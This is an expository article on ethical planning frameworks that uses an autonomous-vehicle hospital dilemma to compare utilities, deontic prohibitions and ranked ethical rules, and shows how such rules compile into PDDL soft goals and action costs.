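# Ethical planning frameworks that attach ethical features to plans by rule

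## Planning, ethical theories and the hospital dilemma

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions leading from a known situation to a goal. Ethical planning adds moral considerations to that search. A plan can reach its goal and still involve lying to someone or injuring them, and an ordinary planner treats such a plan like any other unless a person has written the moral difference into its input.

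Ethics can be written into a planner in several ways. One is to use ethical rules, which attach a feature such as "dishonest" to a plan when a stated condition holds, so that the planner can rank plans by their features. Before introducing these rules, Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020) took a simpler approach in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, assigning numbers to outcomes and adding a list of prohibitions. (ASP is answer set programming, a form of logic programming.) They presented the idea in a workshop talk and a short paper of the same title. The talk includes the hospital dilemma, an example small enough to work through by hand.

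### Classical planning

Classical planning makes the search manageable by modelling a simplified world. Nau (2025) lists the assumptions in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*: the world is finite and static, changing only when its single actor changes it. Actions happen one at a time, without an explicit clock, and each has a single outcome that the planner knows beforehand. Few real settings meet these assumptions, but Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) note in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* that such models can still be worthwhile because they are relatively easy to build and use.

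A classical planner describes the world with fluents, which are variables that can change, such as a vehicle's location or the position of a toll barrier. Each fluent has a finite list of possible values, and a state assigns one value to every fluent. Descriptions are much more compact when fluents can have more than two values. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a delivery problem with two parcels, three cars and a truck. The problem takes 35 variables when written in true-or-false statements ("parcel 1 is at A", "parcel 1 is in the truck"), but only six fluents when each one gives the location of a parcel or vehicle.

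Operators, or actions, turn one state into another. An operator has preconditions, the values that certain fluents must have before the planner can use it, and effects, the values that it gives to certain fluents afterwards. Jedwabny and colleagues use a reduced form of Helmert's formalism and write an operator as a pair *a* = ⟨pre, eff⟩. The operator is possible in a state *s* exactly when *s* contains everything in pre. In the successor state, succ(*s*, *a*), each fluent in eff takes the value given there, and every other fluent keeps its old value.

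A planning task then has four parts: the fluents *V*, the initial state *s*₀, the goal *s*\* and the operators *O*. The goal fixes the values of some fluents and leaves the rest open. A plan is a sequence of operators *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, each of them possible at the point where it occurs, whose last state contains the goal:

*s*\* ⊆ succ(… succ(succ(*s*₀, *a*₁), *a*₂) …, *a*ₙ)

Finding a plan can be very hard, even though checking a proposed one only requires running through it. Each additional true-or-false fluent doubles the number of states, and Helmert notes that deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can decide using memory that grows moderately with the size of the task, but the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst cases. This difficulty is a good reason to reuse planners that specialists have spent decades tuning,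 such as Helmert's Fast Downward, instead of writing a new one for ethics.

Those planners share an input language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed it for a planning competition and meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, which covers what facts there can be, what actions are possible and what they change. They deliberately left out advice on which actions to use for which goals. In one of their examples, a briefcase contains a paycheck, and the owner wants the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents. A correct plan takes the paycheck out first, but only because the goal includes the paycheck's location. Without that clause, a planner may carry the paycheck to the office, since nothing in the physics marks this as a mistake. The same is true of lies and fines.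 Later versions of PDDL added numerical measures of plan quality and preferences between plans, which can encode moral information, but a person still has to supply it.

### The hospital dilemma

An autonomous vehicle has to take its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. It can use a slow side road or a fast highway. To get onto the highway, it must pass a toll and present an identity. If it presents its own identity, A, it receives a fine. If it presents another identity, B, it pays nothing but has lied. Jedwabny and colleagues do not explain why the vehicle's own identity should bring a fine.

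The model has five fluents and seven operators. The fluent `at` has the values house, sideroute, toll, highway and hospital. The other four fluents, `toll_barrier_open`, `has_fine`, `lied` and `took_highway`, are true or false. In the initial state, the vehicle is at the house and these four fluents are false. The goal is `at = hospital`.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| go(house, sideroute) | the vehicle is at the house | it is now on the side road |
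| go(sideroute, hospital) | the vehicle is on the side road | it is now at the hospital |
| go(house, toll) | the vehicle is at the house | it is now at the toll |
| present_toll_id(A) | the vehicle is at the toll and the barrier is closed | the barrier opens and `has_fine` becomes true |
| present_toll_id(B) | the vehicle is at the toll and the barrier is closed | the barrier opens and `lied` becomes true |
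| go(toll, highway) | the vehicle is at the toll and the barrier is open | it is now on the highway and `took_highway` becomes true |
| go(highway, hospital) | the vehicle is on the highway | it is now at the hospital |

In PDDL, the operator for the false identity could look like this:

```
(:action present-toll-id-b
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at toll) (not (toll-barrier-open)))
  :effect (and (toll-barrier-open) (lied)))
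```

The five fluents allow 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states, and the vehicle can reach ten of them. Exactly three plans lead to the hospital. The vehicle can take the side road (two actions), or it can drive to the toll, present A or B, enter the highway and drive on (four actions either way).

The fluents `has_fine`, `lied` and `took_highway` record what the vehicle has done. They do not affect what it can do, because no operator has them among its preconditions. Without them, the plan with the lie and the plan with the fine would end in the same state, and a judgement of final states could not distinguish the two plans. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, also judge outcomes by the final state, and they make the modeller responsible for carrying morally relevant facts forward to it. In the hospital model, the modeller does this by adding these three fluents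 by hand.

A planner given only the goal accepts all three plans. If it looks for the fewest actions, it returns the side road, which is slower but takes fewer steps. Ethics plays no part in this choice, and the model does not represent time. The model also leaves out any chance that someone detects the lie, so identity B always opens the barrier.

### Consequentialism as a utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that moral rightness depends only on consequences. Philosophers disagree about what makes consequences good and for whom. A planner can work without an answer to most of these questions, provided that someone supplies a way to compare outcomes.

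Jedwabny and colleagues use what they call a consequentialist base, which orders sets of fluent values from worse to better. The usual way to produce this ordering is to assign a number to each value of each fluent with a utility function *u* and add the numbers up. Adding them is a further assumption about how the parts of an outcome determine its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between consequentialists who build the value of an outcome from the values of its parts and those who rank whole outcomes directly, some of whom hold that a combination can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. With a sum, a lie lowers the total by the same amount whether it gets somebody to hospital faster or serves no purpose.

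In the hospital dilemma, Jedwabny and colleagues assign a utility of 10 to being at the hospital, 5 to having taken the highway, −6 to having been fined and −2 to having lied. Everything else has a utility of 0.

| Plan | Sum in the final state | Total | `lied` in the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 10 | false |
| Highway with fine | 10 + 5 − 6 | 9 | false |
| Highway with lie | 10 + 5 − 2 | 13 | true |

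The plan with the lie scores clearly higher than the other two. Lindner and colleagues' utilitarian test for whole plans gives the same result. Under this test, a plan is permissible if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state. The plan with the lie ends in a state with utility 13, and none of the ten reachable states exceeds that, so this plan passes and the other two fail.

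The result depends heavily on the −2 assigned to lying. If *x* is the penalty for lying, the plan with the lie totals 15 − *x*, so it beats the side road when *x* is below 5 and loses when *x* is above 5. The talk offers no argument for choosing 2 over 6, and an illustration hardly needs one. The designers of a real vehicle would need one, and it is not obvious where they would find it.

The small penalty at least matches a recognisable moral position. According to the encyclopedia, some consequentialists count false belief as bad in itself, so an agent ought not to lie without a good reason, even when the lie hurts nobody. With a penalty of 2 for lying and a value of 5 for a faster trip to hospital, lying is bad, but the faster trip is a good enough reason to do it.

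### Deontology as a set of norms

Many people would reject the bargain whatever the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar deontological theories hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. On these theories, an agent must obey a moral norm even when breaking it once would prevent several other violations.

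For a planner, this becomes a set of norms that mark some states or actions as off limits and others as compulsory. Jedwabny and colleagues write a norm as a pair: a type, which is either obligation or prohibition, and a set of fluent values. Their complete model adds the utility function *u* and a set of norms *B* to the planning task, which makes it a six-part object ⟨*V*, *s*₀, *s*\*, *O*, *u*, *B*⟩. In the hospital dilemma *B* has one member:

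⟨prohibition, {lied = true}⟩

This norm rules out the plan that includes the lie. Two permissible plans remain, and the prohibition does not distinguish between them. The vehicle takes the side road because that plan has the higher utility, 10 against 9.

A prohibition differs in kind from a large penalty because it holds however valuable the highway is. With a penalty, raising the highway's value from 5 to 1,000 makes the lie score higher again, unless somebody raises the penalty to match. But if the side road were closed and the toll accepted only identity B, a prohibition would leave no permissible plan, and the passengers would stay at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate position, held by consequentialists who rank violations of rights ahead of every other harm, so that no amount of other benefit can outweigh one. Planners can copy this with a lexicographic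 ordering, which compares plans on the most important criterion first and uses lower ones only to break ties. If lying is at the top of the ordering, the vehicle takes the side road while it is open, but still gets the passengers to hospital when a lie is the only way.

The norm here applies to a fluent, `lied`, which stays true once it has become true. If the vehicle had lied to somebody before the trip began, every plan would contain a forbidden state, including the innocent drive down the side road. Lindner and colleagues attach moral value to actions instead, and their deontological test requires that no action in the plan be intrinsically bad. With a negative value on `present_toll_id(B)`, that test would also rule out the lie, but it would still permit the side road despite the earlier lie. The talk also gives ⟨obligation, {took_highway = true}⟩ as an example, but `took_highway` is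 false at the house, so no plan could satisfy the obligation at every moment, and somebody has to specify when it must be met.

Neither device accounts for the agent's intentions, which many deontologists think decisive. The principle of double effect includes intention in two of its five conditions.

### Why single actions are too small a unit

A planner builds a plan action by action, so it is tempting to apply the ethical test at each step. Jedwabny and colleagues do this in their paper. Write Poss(*s*) for the actions that are possible in state *s*, Eff(*a*) for the effects of an action *a*, and ≺ for "worse than". Their definition is:

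*a* is permitted in *s* if and only if there is no *a*′ in Poss(*s*) with Eff(*a*) ≺ Eff(*a*′)

In the vehicle example, with the utilities alone and no prohibition, the definition gives no guidance at the one point where the vehicle chooses between its routes. At the house, the vehicle can leave for the side road or for the toll. Each action changes only the vehicle's location, and both new locations have a utility of 0, so the actions tie and the definition permits both. Strictly, the paper requires a total order, which would have to rank one of two different sets above the other. But sums of utilities can tie, and the program in the talk forbids an action only if its sum is lower than another's.

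At the toll, however, the definition permits only the lie, because presenting A scores −6 and presenting B scores −2. Every later step offers a single possible action. Two complete plans therefore remain, the side road (10 points) and the lie (13 points), and a planner could return either. The definition was meant to select the action with the best consequences, but it does not distinguish the best plan in the dilemma from one that is three points worse.

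Lindner and colleagues observe that judging each action in isolation also rules out any action that lowers utility for a while, even when a much better result depends on it. Their planning formalism always includes an empty action, which changes nothing. If the hospital vehicle has this option at the toll, doing nothing scores 0, which beats both −2 and −6, so the test forbids the vehicle to present any identity. This rules out both highway plans, including the one with the highest total.

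Their remedy is to judge the plan as a whole. In the hospital dilemma this means comparing the totals 10, 9 and 13, which appear in the talk's diagram of states but which its step-by-step test never compares. Whether one judges single actions or whole plans matters less for a prohibition on lying, because a lie is a single action and can be found by checking that action alone. But the planner still has to compare whole plans to choose between the side road and the fine.

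### Answer set programming and the need for explanation

Answer set programming is a way of solving search problems by writing them as logical rules. A solver returns answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules do not support. This suits planning well, because one rule can require exactly one action at each time step and another can require the goal to hold after a fixed number of steps, so that each answer set describes a plan. Existing software translates PDDL into such rules.

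In the program that Jedwabny and colleagues show, the ethical part is short. Facts such as `utility(lied, true, -2)` specify the utilities. One rule adds up the utilities of an action's effects, another marks an action as forbidden if a different possible action has a higher sum, and a constraint discards every answer set that contains a forbidden action. The full program published with the paper deals with the trolley dilemma, in which a bystander can save several people, but one other person dies as a result.

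None of this requires answer set programming, and the paper does not claim that it does. It argues that most ethical planners amount to translating ethical constraints into utilities or preferences, and that planners that handle preferences already exist, so it asks what makes ethical planning technically difficult. Its hypothesis is that ethical planning differs in its critical need for explanation, which is why it uses answer set programming. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, similarly hold that even verified ethical behaviour does not justify trust in a machine unless the machine can also explain its decisions.

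A logic program's conclusions are easier to explain because each follows from rules that a person can read. Researchers have built methods that show how a conclusion was reached, either as a graph of the statements that support it or as arguments and the objections that defeat them. Jedwabny and colleagues propose to apply these methods to ethical plans. Their paper reports no experiment, so it is still unknown whether a passenger would find these explanations helpful.

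If the passenger asked why the vehicle did not present its own identity, the vehicle could answer that doing so scored −6 and another action scored −2. This describes the computation accurately but is a poor moral explanation, because honesty, money and speed all went into the same sum and the answer mentions none of them. An explanation can only draw on what the model contains, so a model that records "dishonest" as a feature of the plan supports a better moral explanation than one that records the number 13. Ethical planning frameworks differ in what they attach to a plan, how they attach it, and how they weigh the results.

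## Ethical rules that attach features to plans

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021) introduced ethical rules in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, a year after their work with answer set programming, because existing planners offered no simple and direct way to handle moral properties. The designer leaves the operators unchanged and lists the morally relevant events in separate rules. A ranking sets which of them matter most, and the planner then searches for the plan with the best features.

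In the earlier ETHAN system, described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a planner already labelled each candidate plan with the ethical principles it affects. The 2021 paper puts the conditions for such labels into explicit rules. It claims that these rules can capture various ethical theories and combine their strengths, and that a planning problem with ethical rules can be converted into an ordinary one with soft goals, conditions the planner should satisfy if it can. Jedwabny developed the approach further in his 2022 doctoral thesis at Montpellier, which includes PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing such rules.

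### The parts of a rule

The formal definition below is a reconstruction based on the planning formalism that the same authors used in 2020. It is consistent with the abstract of the 2021 paper and with two later accounts of the construct. The symbols, the list of triggers and the lexicographic comparison come from the reconstruction, and the original may present them differently.

An ethical rule has three parts:

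*r* = ⟨*C*, *t*, *F*⟩

*C* is a possibly empty set of fluent values. The trigger *t* is either an operator or one of the words `every` (for every state the plan passes through) and `final` (for its last state). *C* and *t* form the activation condition. *F* is a set of one or more ethical features.

Take a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that passes through the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ. The trigger determines when the rule fires:

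- If *t* is an operator, the rule fires at step *i* when *a*ᵢ = *t* and *C* ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁. The condition has to hold at the moment when the vehicle acts.
- If *t* is `every`, the rule fires once for each state *s*ᵢ with *C* ⊆ *s*ᵢ.
- If *t* is `final`, the rule fires once if *C* ⊆ *s*ₙ.

Each time a rule fires, it attaches the features in *F* to the plan. Each feature is either good or bad. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a system that helps people write ethical rules, and gives dishonesty as an example of a bad feature. Users of the system rate each feature's significance from 1 to 5. This scale may be specific to the system, but any scale works for a lexicographic comparison because only the order of the ranks matters.

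To compare plans, let *v*ₖ(π) be the number of good features of rank *k* that plan π has, minus the number of bad ones. If *K* is the highest rank, each plan has a list of scores with the most important first:

*v*(π) = (*v*_K(π), …, *v*₂(π), *v*₁(π))

Plan π is better than plan π′ if it has the higher score at the first position where their lists differ. Any two plans can therefore be compared, although they may tie. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the 2021 framework as creating "a linearization from a ranking over ethical rules", meaning that it arranges plans in a single line from best to worst.

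Kolker and colleagues mention a ranking of rules, whereas the abstract of the 2021 paper mentions preferences among features. The difference matters when two rules attach the same feature. Suppose one rule marks it as dishonest for the vehicle to give a false identity at the toll, and another marks it as dishonest to tell a frightened passenger that they are nearly there. If the rules are ranked, the first lie can count for more than the second. Ranking the features instead makes both lies count equally, unless the designer adds another feature, such as "fraudulent", to separate them. The examples below rank features.

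### Three rules for the hospital dilemma

Three rules can cover the moral differences between the plans in the hospital dilemma:

| Rule | Condition *C* | Trigger *t* | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | none | present_toll_id(B) | dishonest (bad) |
| R2 | `has_fine = true` | final | fined (bad) |
| R3 | `took_highway = true` | final | prompt (good) |

R1 expresses a prohibition. It names an operator and has no further condition, so it fires whenever the vehicle presents the false identity, whatever good comes of it. In their 2020 talk, Jedwabny and colleagues described deontological planners as functions that take a state and an action and return "permissible" or "forbidden". R1 takes the same input but returns a feature, and the ranking determines how much that feature counts. R1 applies to the act of lying, so a lie told before the trip does not count against an innocent drive down the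 side road, whereas it did under the prohibition on the fluent `lied`.

R2 and R3 express consequentialist judgements. They depend only on the final state, where `took_highway` still records which route the vehicle took.

Suppose the designer gives "dishonest" rank 3, "fined" rank 2 and "prompt" rank 1. The three plans then compare as follows:

| Plan | Rules that fire | Features | Scores (rank 3, 2, 1) |
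|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | none | none | (0, 0, 0) |
| Highway with fine | R2, R3 | fined, prompt | (0, −1, 1) |
| Highway with lie | R1, R3 | dishonest, prompt | (−1, 0, 1) |

The lie ranks last because it has the lowest score in the first position. The other two plans tie there, but the side road scores higher in the second. The vehicle therefore takes the side road, as it did in the 2020 model with the prohibition.

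The rules by themselves do not favour any of the plans. Three features allow six strict rankings, and each one gives a different result:

| Ranking of features, most important first | Order of plans, best first |
|---|---|
| dishonest, fined, prompt | side road, fine, lie |
| dishonest, prompt, fined | fine, side road, lie |
| fined, dishonest, prompt | side road, lie, fine |
| fined, prompt, dishonest | lie, side road, fine |
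| prompt, dishonest, fined | fine, lie, side road |
| prompt, fined, dishonest | lie, fine, side road |

The six rankings in the table produce all six possible orders of the three plans. A designer who dislikes the result can therefore get any other order by changing the ranks and leaving the rules as they are. The ranking needs a moral justification just as much as the utilities in the 2020 talk did, but it is easier to argue about because people can discuss whether honesty matters more than speed without first agreeing on what number to assign to a lie.

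A rule's trigger also affects which plan is chosen. Suppose the vehicle starts with an unpaid fine, so `has_fine` is already true. R2 then fires on all three plans, and "fined" no longer distinguishes them. With the original ranks, the side road scores (0, −1, 0) and the highway with the fine scores (0, −1, 1), so the vehicle drives to the toll and collects a second fine. This mistake occurs because a true-or-false fluent cannot record two fines. A rule triggered by `present_toll_id(A)` would avoid it, since it would fire only when the vehicle incurs a new fine.

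### The emergency

Zhong and colleagues use an autonomous vehicle to illustrate how judgements can depend on context. A passenger's urgent need for medical attention may justify an unauthorised shortcut to the hospital. On a leisure trip, the vehicle may do better to follow the usual traffic rules. The same principle of helping people applies in both cases but leads to different actions.

The hospital model can represent this with one more fluent, `emergency`, and one more rule:

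R4 = ⟨{emergency = true}, go(house, sideroute), {gravely delayed}⟩

The new feature is bad and has rank 4, above dishonesty. The seven operators are unchanged. None of them contains `emergency`, so it keeps its initial value throughout the trip. The number of possible states doubles from 80 to 160, but the vehicle can still reach only ten of them from any starting state, and the same three plans lead to the hospital.

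| Plan | Scores on an ordinary trip (rank 4, 3, 2, 1) | Scores in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Highway with fine | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) |
| Highway with lie | (0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0, 1) |

On an ordinary trip, R4 does not fire and the side road is still the best plan. In an emergency, the side road ranks last, and the vehicle takes the highway and accepts the fine. It does not lie, because it can hurry without lying. If the toll accepted only identity B, the plan with the fine would no longer be possible, and the vehicle would lie in an emergency but take the side road on an ordinary trip.

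This is good evidence that ethical rules can combine the strengths of different theories. The utilities in the 2020 talk favour the lie even on an ordinary trip, and the prohibition rules it out even when it is the only quick way to get a dying patient to hospital. Many people would reject both results. The four rules avoid them by ranking honesty above convenience but below a patient's life. The features can also be used to explain to a passenger that the vehicle accepted a fine because the side road would have gravely delayed a patient and using the other identity would have been dishonest.

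R4 combines an act that triggers it, circumstances it depends on, and a consequence that motivates it, namely the patient's late arrival. The model does not represent time, so the rule treats the choice of the side road as a sign of delay. If a traffic jam made the highway slower, R4 would still penalise the side road unless the designer had foreseen the jam and added a condition for it.

The designer could also keep the three original rules and move "prompt" to the top of the ranking in emergencies. This gives the same order of plans, as the fifth row of the table of rankings shows. However, someone would have to select the right ranking before each trip, and it would apply to the whole plan, even if only part of the trip were urgent. A condition in a rule can distinguish the urgent part from the rest. For example, if the vehicle takes a patient to the hospital and then delivers a parcel,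 the operator for dropping off the patient can set `emergency` to false.

### How much of an ethical theory the rules capture

In a weak sense, ethical rules can easily capture any theory that ranks plans from best to worst. If the designer can write a condition for each plan that only that plan meets, the rules can give each plan its own good feature, and ranking these features can produce any order of plans. But such rules only copy verdicts that somebody has already worked out. It is harder to write a short set of rules that also gives the theory's verdict in situations the designer did not consider.

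Utilitarianism is difficult in this respect because it depends on amounts of benefit and harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, it counts equal benefits or harms the same no matter who receives them, then adds them all up. A lexicographic ranking can put plans in the same order as such sums in a particular case. For example, the feature order "fined, prompt, dishonest" ranks the plans as lie, side road, fine, the same order as their totals in the 2020 talk (13, 10 and 9).

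The utilitarian planner and the ranking disagree if the highway has three tolls and each requires a lie about identity. If every lie subtracts 2 points, the highway plan totals 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, so the utilitarian planner switches to the side road, which has 10. The ranking still favours the highway, because dishonesty matters only when plans tie on promptness, however many lies a plan contains. The designer can fix this by giving each feature a weight and adding the weights up, but the rules then amount to a utility function with named terms.

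Deontological prohibitions fit better, since a rule can mark an act as wrong whatever its effects. But a ranking only puts the forbidden plan last. When no honest plan exists, the planner returns the dishonest one. It cannot recommend staying at home, because a plan has to reach the goal. To make the prohibition absolute, a designer has to add a separate step that discards every plan with the feature "dishonest". A ranking that counts each lie also favours a plan with one lie over a plan with two, whereas an absolute prohibition forbids both.

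Applying the principle of double effect, which is rooted in Catholic theology, requires information that ethical rules do not contain. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis (2024) says that the agent must intend some good consequence and no bad one, no bad consequence may be the causal means to a good one, and the consequences must be good on balance. Her formal model includes mechanisms, which describe how each consequence depends on actions, background facts and other consequences.

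An ethical rule has no such component. It applies to one state, or to one operator and the state in which the vehicle uses it, so it cannot distinguish a plan that uses a harm to reach the goal from one that only causes the harm along the way. A designer can write a rule such as "this operator harms someone as a means", but the designer must then apply the principle beforehand, and the planner only looks up the result.

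Rules have a similar problem when the order of events matters. An apology after an injury differs from one before it, and someone can break a promise only after making it. A rule can depend on earlier events only if the modeller has added a fluent that records them, such as `promised` or the hospital model's `lied`.

Jedwabny and colleagues (2020) also mention rule consequentialism and virtue ethics. They describe rule consequentialism as comparing actions by how well they follow a set of ethical rules instead of by their outcomes, which is close to what a planner with ethical rules does. But rule consequentialists also choose the rules for their good consequences, and the designer has to do this before planning begins. They list virtue ethics as one of the three main branches of normative ethics. A rule can attach the feature "honest" to a plan, but honesty as a virtue is a stable trait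 that appears across many decisions and includes the motives behind them. A planner that solves one task at a time has no record of those decisions or motives.

### What the designer has to decide

The four rules leave open several questions that do not affect the hospital dilemma but would affect a larger problem. One is whether a rule that fires repeatedly should count each time. If R2 had the trigger `every`, it would fire three times on the plan with the fine: at the toll after the barrier opens, on the highway and at the hospital. The single fine would then count as three. If a modeller divided the highway into ten stretches, it would count as twelve, although nothing morally important would have changed. Rules with the trigger `every` therefore work best when repeated firings count only once, or when spending longer in a state makes matters worse, as it does for a patient in pain.

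Counting every feature only once causes a different problem. Take the highway with three tolls again, and let the vehicle choose an identity at each. Suppose that presenting A attaches "fined" and presenting B attaches "dishonest", with the original ranks of 3 for "dishonest", 2 for "fined" and 1 for "prompt":

| Identities presented | Scores if features count once | Scores if features count each time |
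|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −3, 1) |
| B, A, A | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −2, 1) |
| B, B, B | (−1, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 1) |

If each feature counts only once, the plan with three lies is better than the plan with one, because lies after the first don't make the plan any worse, while returning to honesty adds a fine. If features count each time they occur, the plan with one lie is better, which is the correct result.

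Counting good features each time they occur creates the opposite danger. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an automated system that manages a company's investments and donates to charity until the company is bankrupt, which they call a positive moral loop. In the hospital model, a rule might attach "courteous" each time the vehicle lets another car go first at the toll. For every plan that passes the toll, there would be a longer plan with one more courtesy and a better score. If "courteous" ranked above "fined", the courteous plans that accept the fine would also beat the side road on an ordinary trip, so there would be no best plan. Kolker and colleagues deal with such loops by setting a budget and discarding any solution whose expected cost exceeds it. A designer of ethical rules could also count bad features each time but good ones only once.

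The designer also has to decide whether good features can make up for bad ones. Suppose R3 attaches "prompt" once for each of *n* passengers. If the planner adds up the ranks as weights, the side road scores 0, the highway with the fine scores *n* − 2 and the highway with the lie scores *n* − 3. With three passengers, the highway with the fine outscores the side road. With four, the highway with the lie does too, so the planner would lie if the toll did not accept identity A. Under the lexicographic comparison, the side road remains best for any number of passengers, because "fined" and "dishonest" both outrank "prompt".

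Neither result is acceptable in every case. Kolker and colleagues object to sums because, if an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition. But the lexicographic comparison implies that one small fine matters more than getting a thousand patients to hospital quickly. Kolker and colleagues also describe a compromise by Stojanovski and colleagues, whose planner first avoids harm and then maximises good. Good deeds then cannot make up for a harm, but they can decide between plans that do equally little harm.

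The lexicographic comparison still allows some offsetting, because it subtracts bad features from good ones of the same rank. If "prompt" and "dishonest" both had rank 3, they would cancel out, and the plan with the lie would tie with the plan that takes the side road. A designer who finds this objectionable can compare the bad features at each rank before the good ones.

Finally, the designer may be unable to rank some of the features, such as a fine and a prompt arrival. Giving them equal rank is not a good substitute, because they would then cancel out and any small further advantage would decide between the plans. A small advantage should not be decisive when nobody knows how to compare the fine with the prompt arrival.

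A planner can avoid ranking altogether by using Pareto dominance. In the definition Kolker and colleagues use, one option dominates another if it is better on at least one consideration and at least as good on all the others. In the hospital dilemma on an ordinary trip, this eliminates none of the three plans, so the planner has no ethical reason to choose one over another. The side road is the only plan with neither bad feature, but it is not prompt. Each highway plan is prompt but has one bad feature that the other highway plan lacks.

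Partial rankings do better. Suppose the designer is sure that dishonesty is worse than a fine but cannot compare either with a prompt arrival. Three of the six rankings in the earlier table agree with this judgement:

- dishonest, fined, prompt
- dishonest, prompt, fined
- prompt, dishonest, fined

All three rankings place the highway with the fine above the highway with the lie, so the planner can eliminate the lie without further moral input. But the side road wins under the first ranking, and the highway with the fine wins under the other two. A framework that puts all plans in a single order has to pick one of these rankings, and the designer's judgement gives no reason to prefer any of them. Someone who sees only the final plan cannot tell that this choice was arbitrary. The planner could instead return both remaining plans, with their features, and leave the choice to the passengers.

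## Compiling ethical rules for ordinary planners

Ordinary planners do not accept ethical rules as input, but compilation lets them solve problems that include such rules. A program rewrites the problem as an equivalent one without ethical rules, and an existing planner solves it. This requires no new planner and no changes to the existing one, and any later improvement to that planner also helps with problems that have ethical rules.

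In *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru compile ethical rules into soft goals. A second compilation can turn these into action costs, which many more planners support. Both steps preserve the designer's ranking only if the weights are right and the planner finds the lowest-cost plan.

### From rules to soft goals

Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* proposed soft goals as part of an extension of PDDL that lets users describe what makes one plan better than another. An ordinary goal must hold at the end of every valid plan, whereas a plan that misses a soft goal is still valid. Green's *PDDL 3.0* explains that the user states a penalty for missing a soft goal.

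The translation below is a reconstruction from the definition of an ethical rule as a condition, a trigger and a set of features. It first adds one fluent for each feature, such as `dishonest`, and sets it to false in the initial state. No operator resets a fluent to false once it is true, so the fluent permanently records that the plan has acquired that feature.

The operators then need effects that set these fluents when a rule fires. In the hospital dilemma, the rule against lying has an operator as its trigger and no further condition, so `present_toll_id(B)` gets an extra effect that makes `dishonest` true. The emergency rule has a condition, so it can be written as a PDDL conditional effect, which takes place only if its condition holds just before the action. The rule's condition has to hold at the same point.

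Finally, each feature gets a soft goal that its fluent be false at the end of the plan if the feature is bad, or true if it is good. The penalty for missing this goal depends on the feature's rank.

For the emergency rule, with a penalty of 8, the result could look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action go-house-sideroute
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (at house)
  :effect (and (not (at house)) (at sideroute)
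               (when (emergency) (gravely-delayed))))

(:goal (and (at hospital)
            (preference no-delay (not (gravely-delayed)))))

(:metric minimize (* 8 (is-violated no-delay)))
```

The last line tells the planner to add 8 to the plan's cost if the preference `no-delay` fails.

Rules about the final state are simpler to compile because the soft goal can refer to the condition itself, without a new fluent. For example, the rule about fines becomes a soft goal that `has_fine` should be false on arrival.

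Rules with the trigger `every` take more work to compile, since their condition may hold halfway through the trip but not at the end. One solution is to give each operator a conditional effect that sets the feature if the condition holds in the state the vehicle is leaving. This covers every state except the last, which the soft goal has to check separately.

### Collect or forgo

Zhong and colleagues use the planner Fast Downward, which accepts action costs but not PDDL's preferences. Keyder and Geffner (2009) prove in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that this is no real limitation, because action costs can express everything that soft goals can.

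They start from problems in which each soft goal *p* has a positive utility *u*(*p*). The utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the soft goals it achieves, minus the cost of its actions. The compiled problem replaces each soft goal with a new hard goal *p*′, which a plan can reach in two ways:

- The action collect(*p*) costs nothing, but *p* must be true.
- The action forgo(*p*) costs *u*(*p*), and *p* must be false.

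The collect and forgo actions become available only after a special action called `end`, which also switches off all the original operators. A plan for the compiled problem therefore starts with an ordinary plan, continues with `end`, and finishes with one collect or forgo action for each soft goal. It cannot both collect and forgo the same goal, because each action removes a precondition that both need and no action can restore.

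Bad features fit the same scheme. Keyder and Geffner replace a negative utility on a condition with an equal positive utility on its opposite, so a penalty of 4 for dishonesty becomes a utility of 4 for avoiding it. Take the original three rules of the hospital dilemma, with weights of 4 for avoiding dishonesty, 2 for avoiding a fine and 1 for being prompt. If driving itself costs nothing, the plans compare as follows:

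| Plan | Soft goals collected | Soft goal forgone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | not dishonest, not fined | prompt | 1 |
| Highway with fine | not dishonest, prompt | not fined | 2 |
| Highway with lie | not fined, prompt | not dishonest | 4 |

The side road is cheapest and the lie most expensive, as the ranking requires.

The proof that this works in general takes only a few lines. Let *c*(π) be the cost of the original actions in plan π, and let *T* be the total utility of all the soft goals. The compiled plan π′ costs *c*(π) plus the utilities of the goals it forgoes. Those utilities equal *T* minus the utilities of the goals it achieves, so:

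cost(π′) = *c*(π) + *T* − (utilities achieved) = *T* − utility(π)

*T* is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest utility. In the hospital dilemma, *T* is 7, and the side road has a utility of 6 and a cost of 1.

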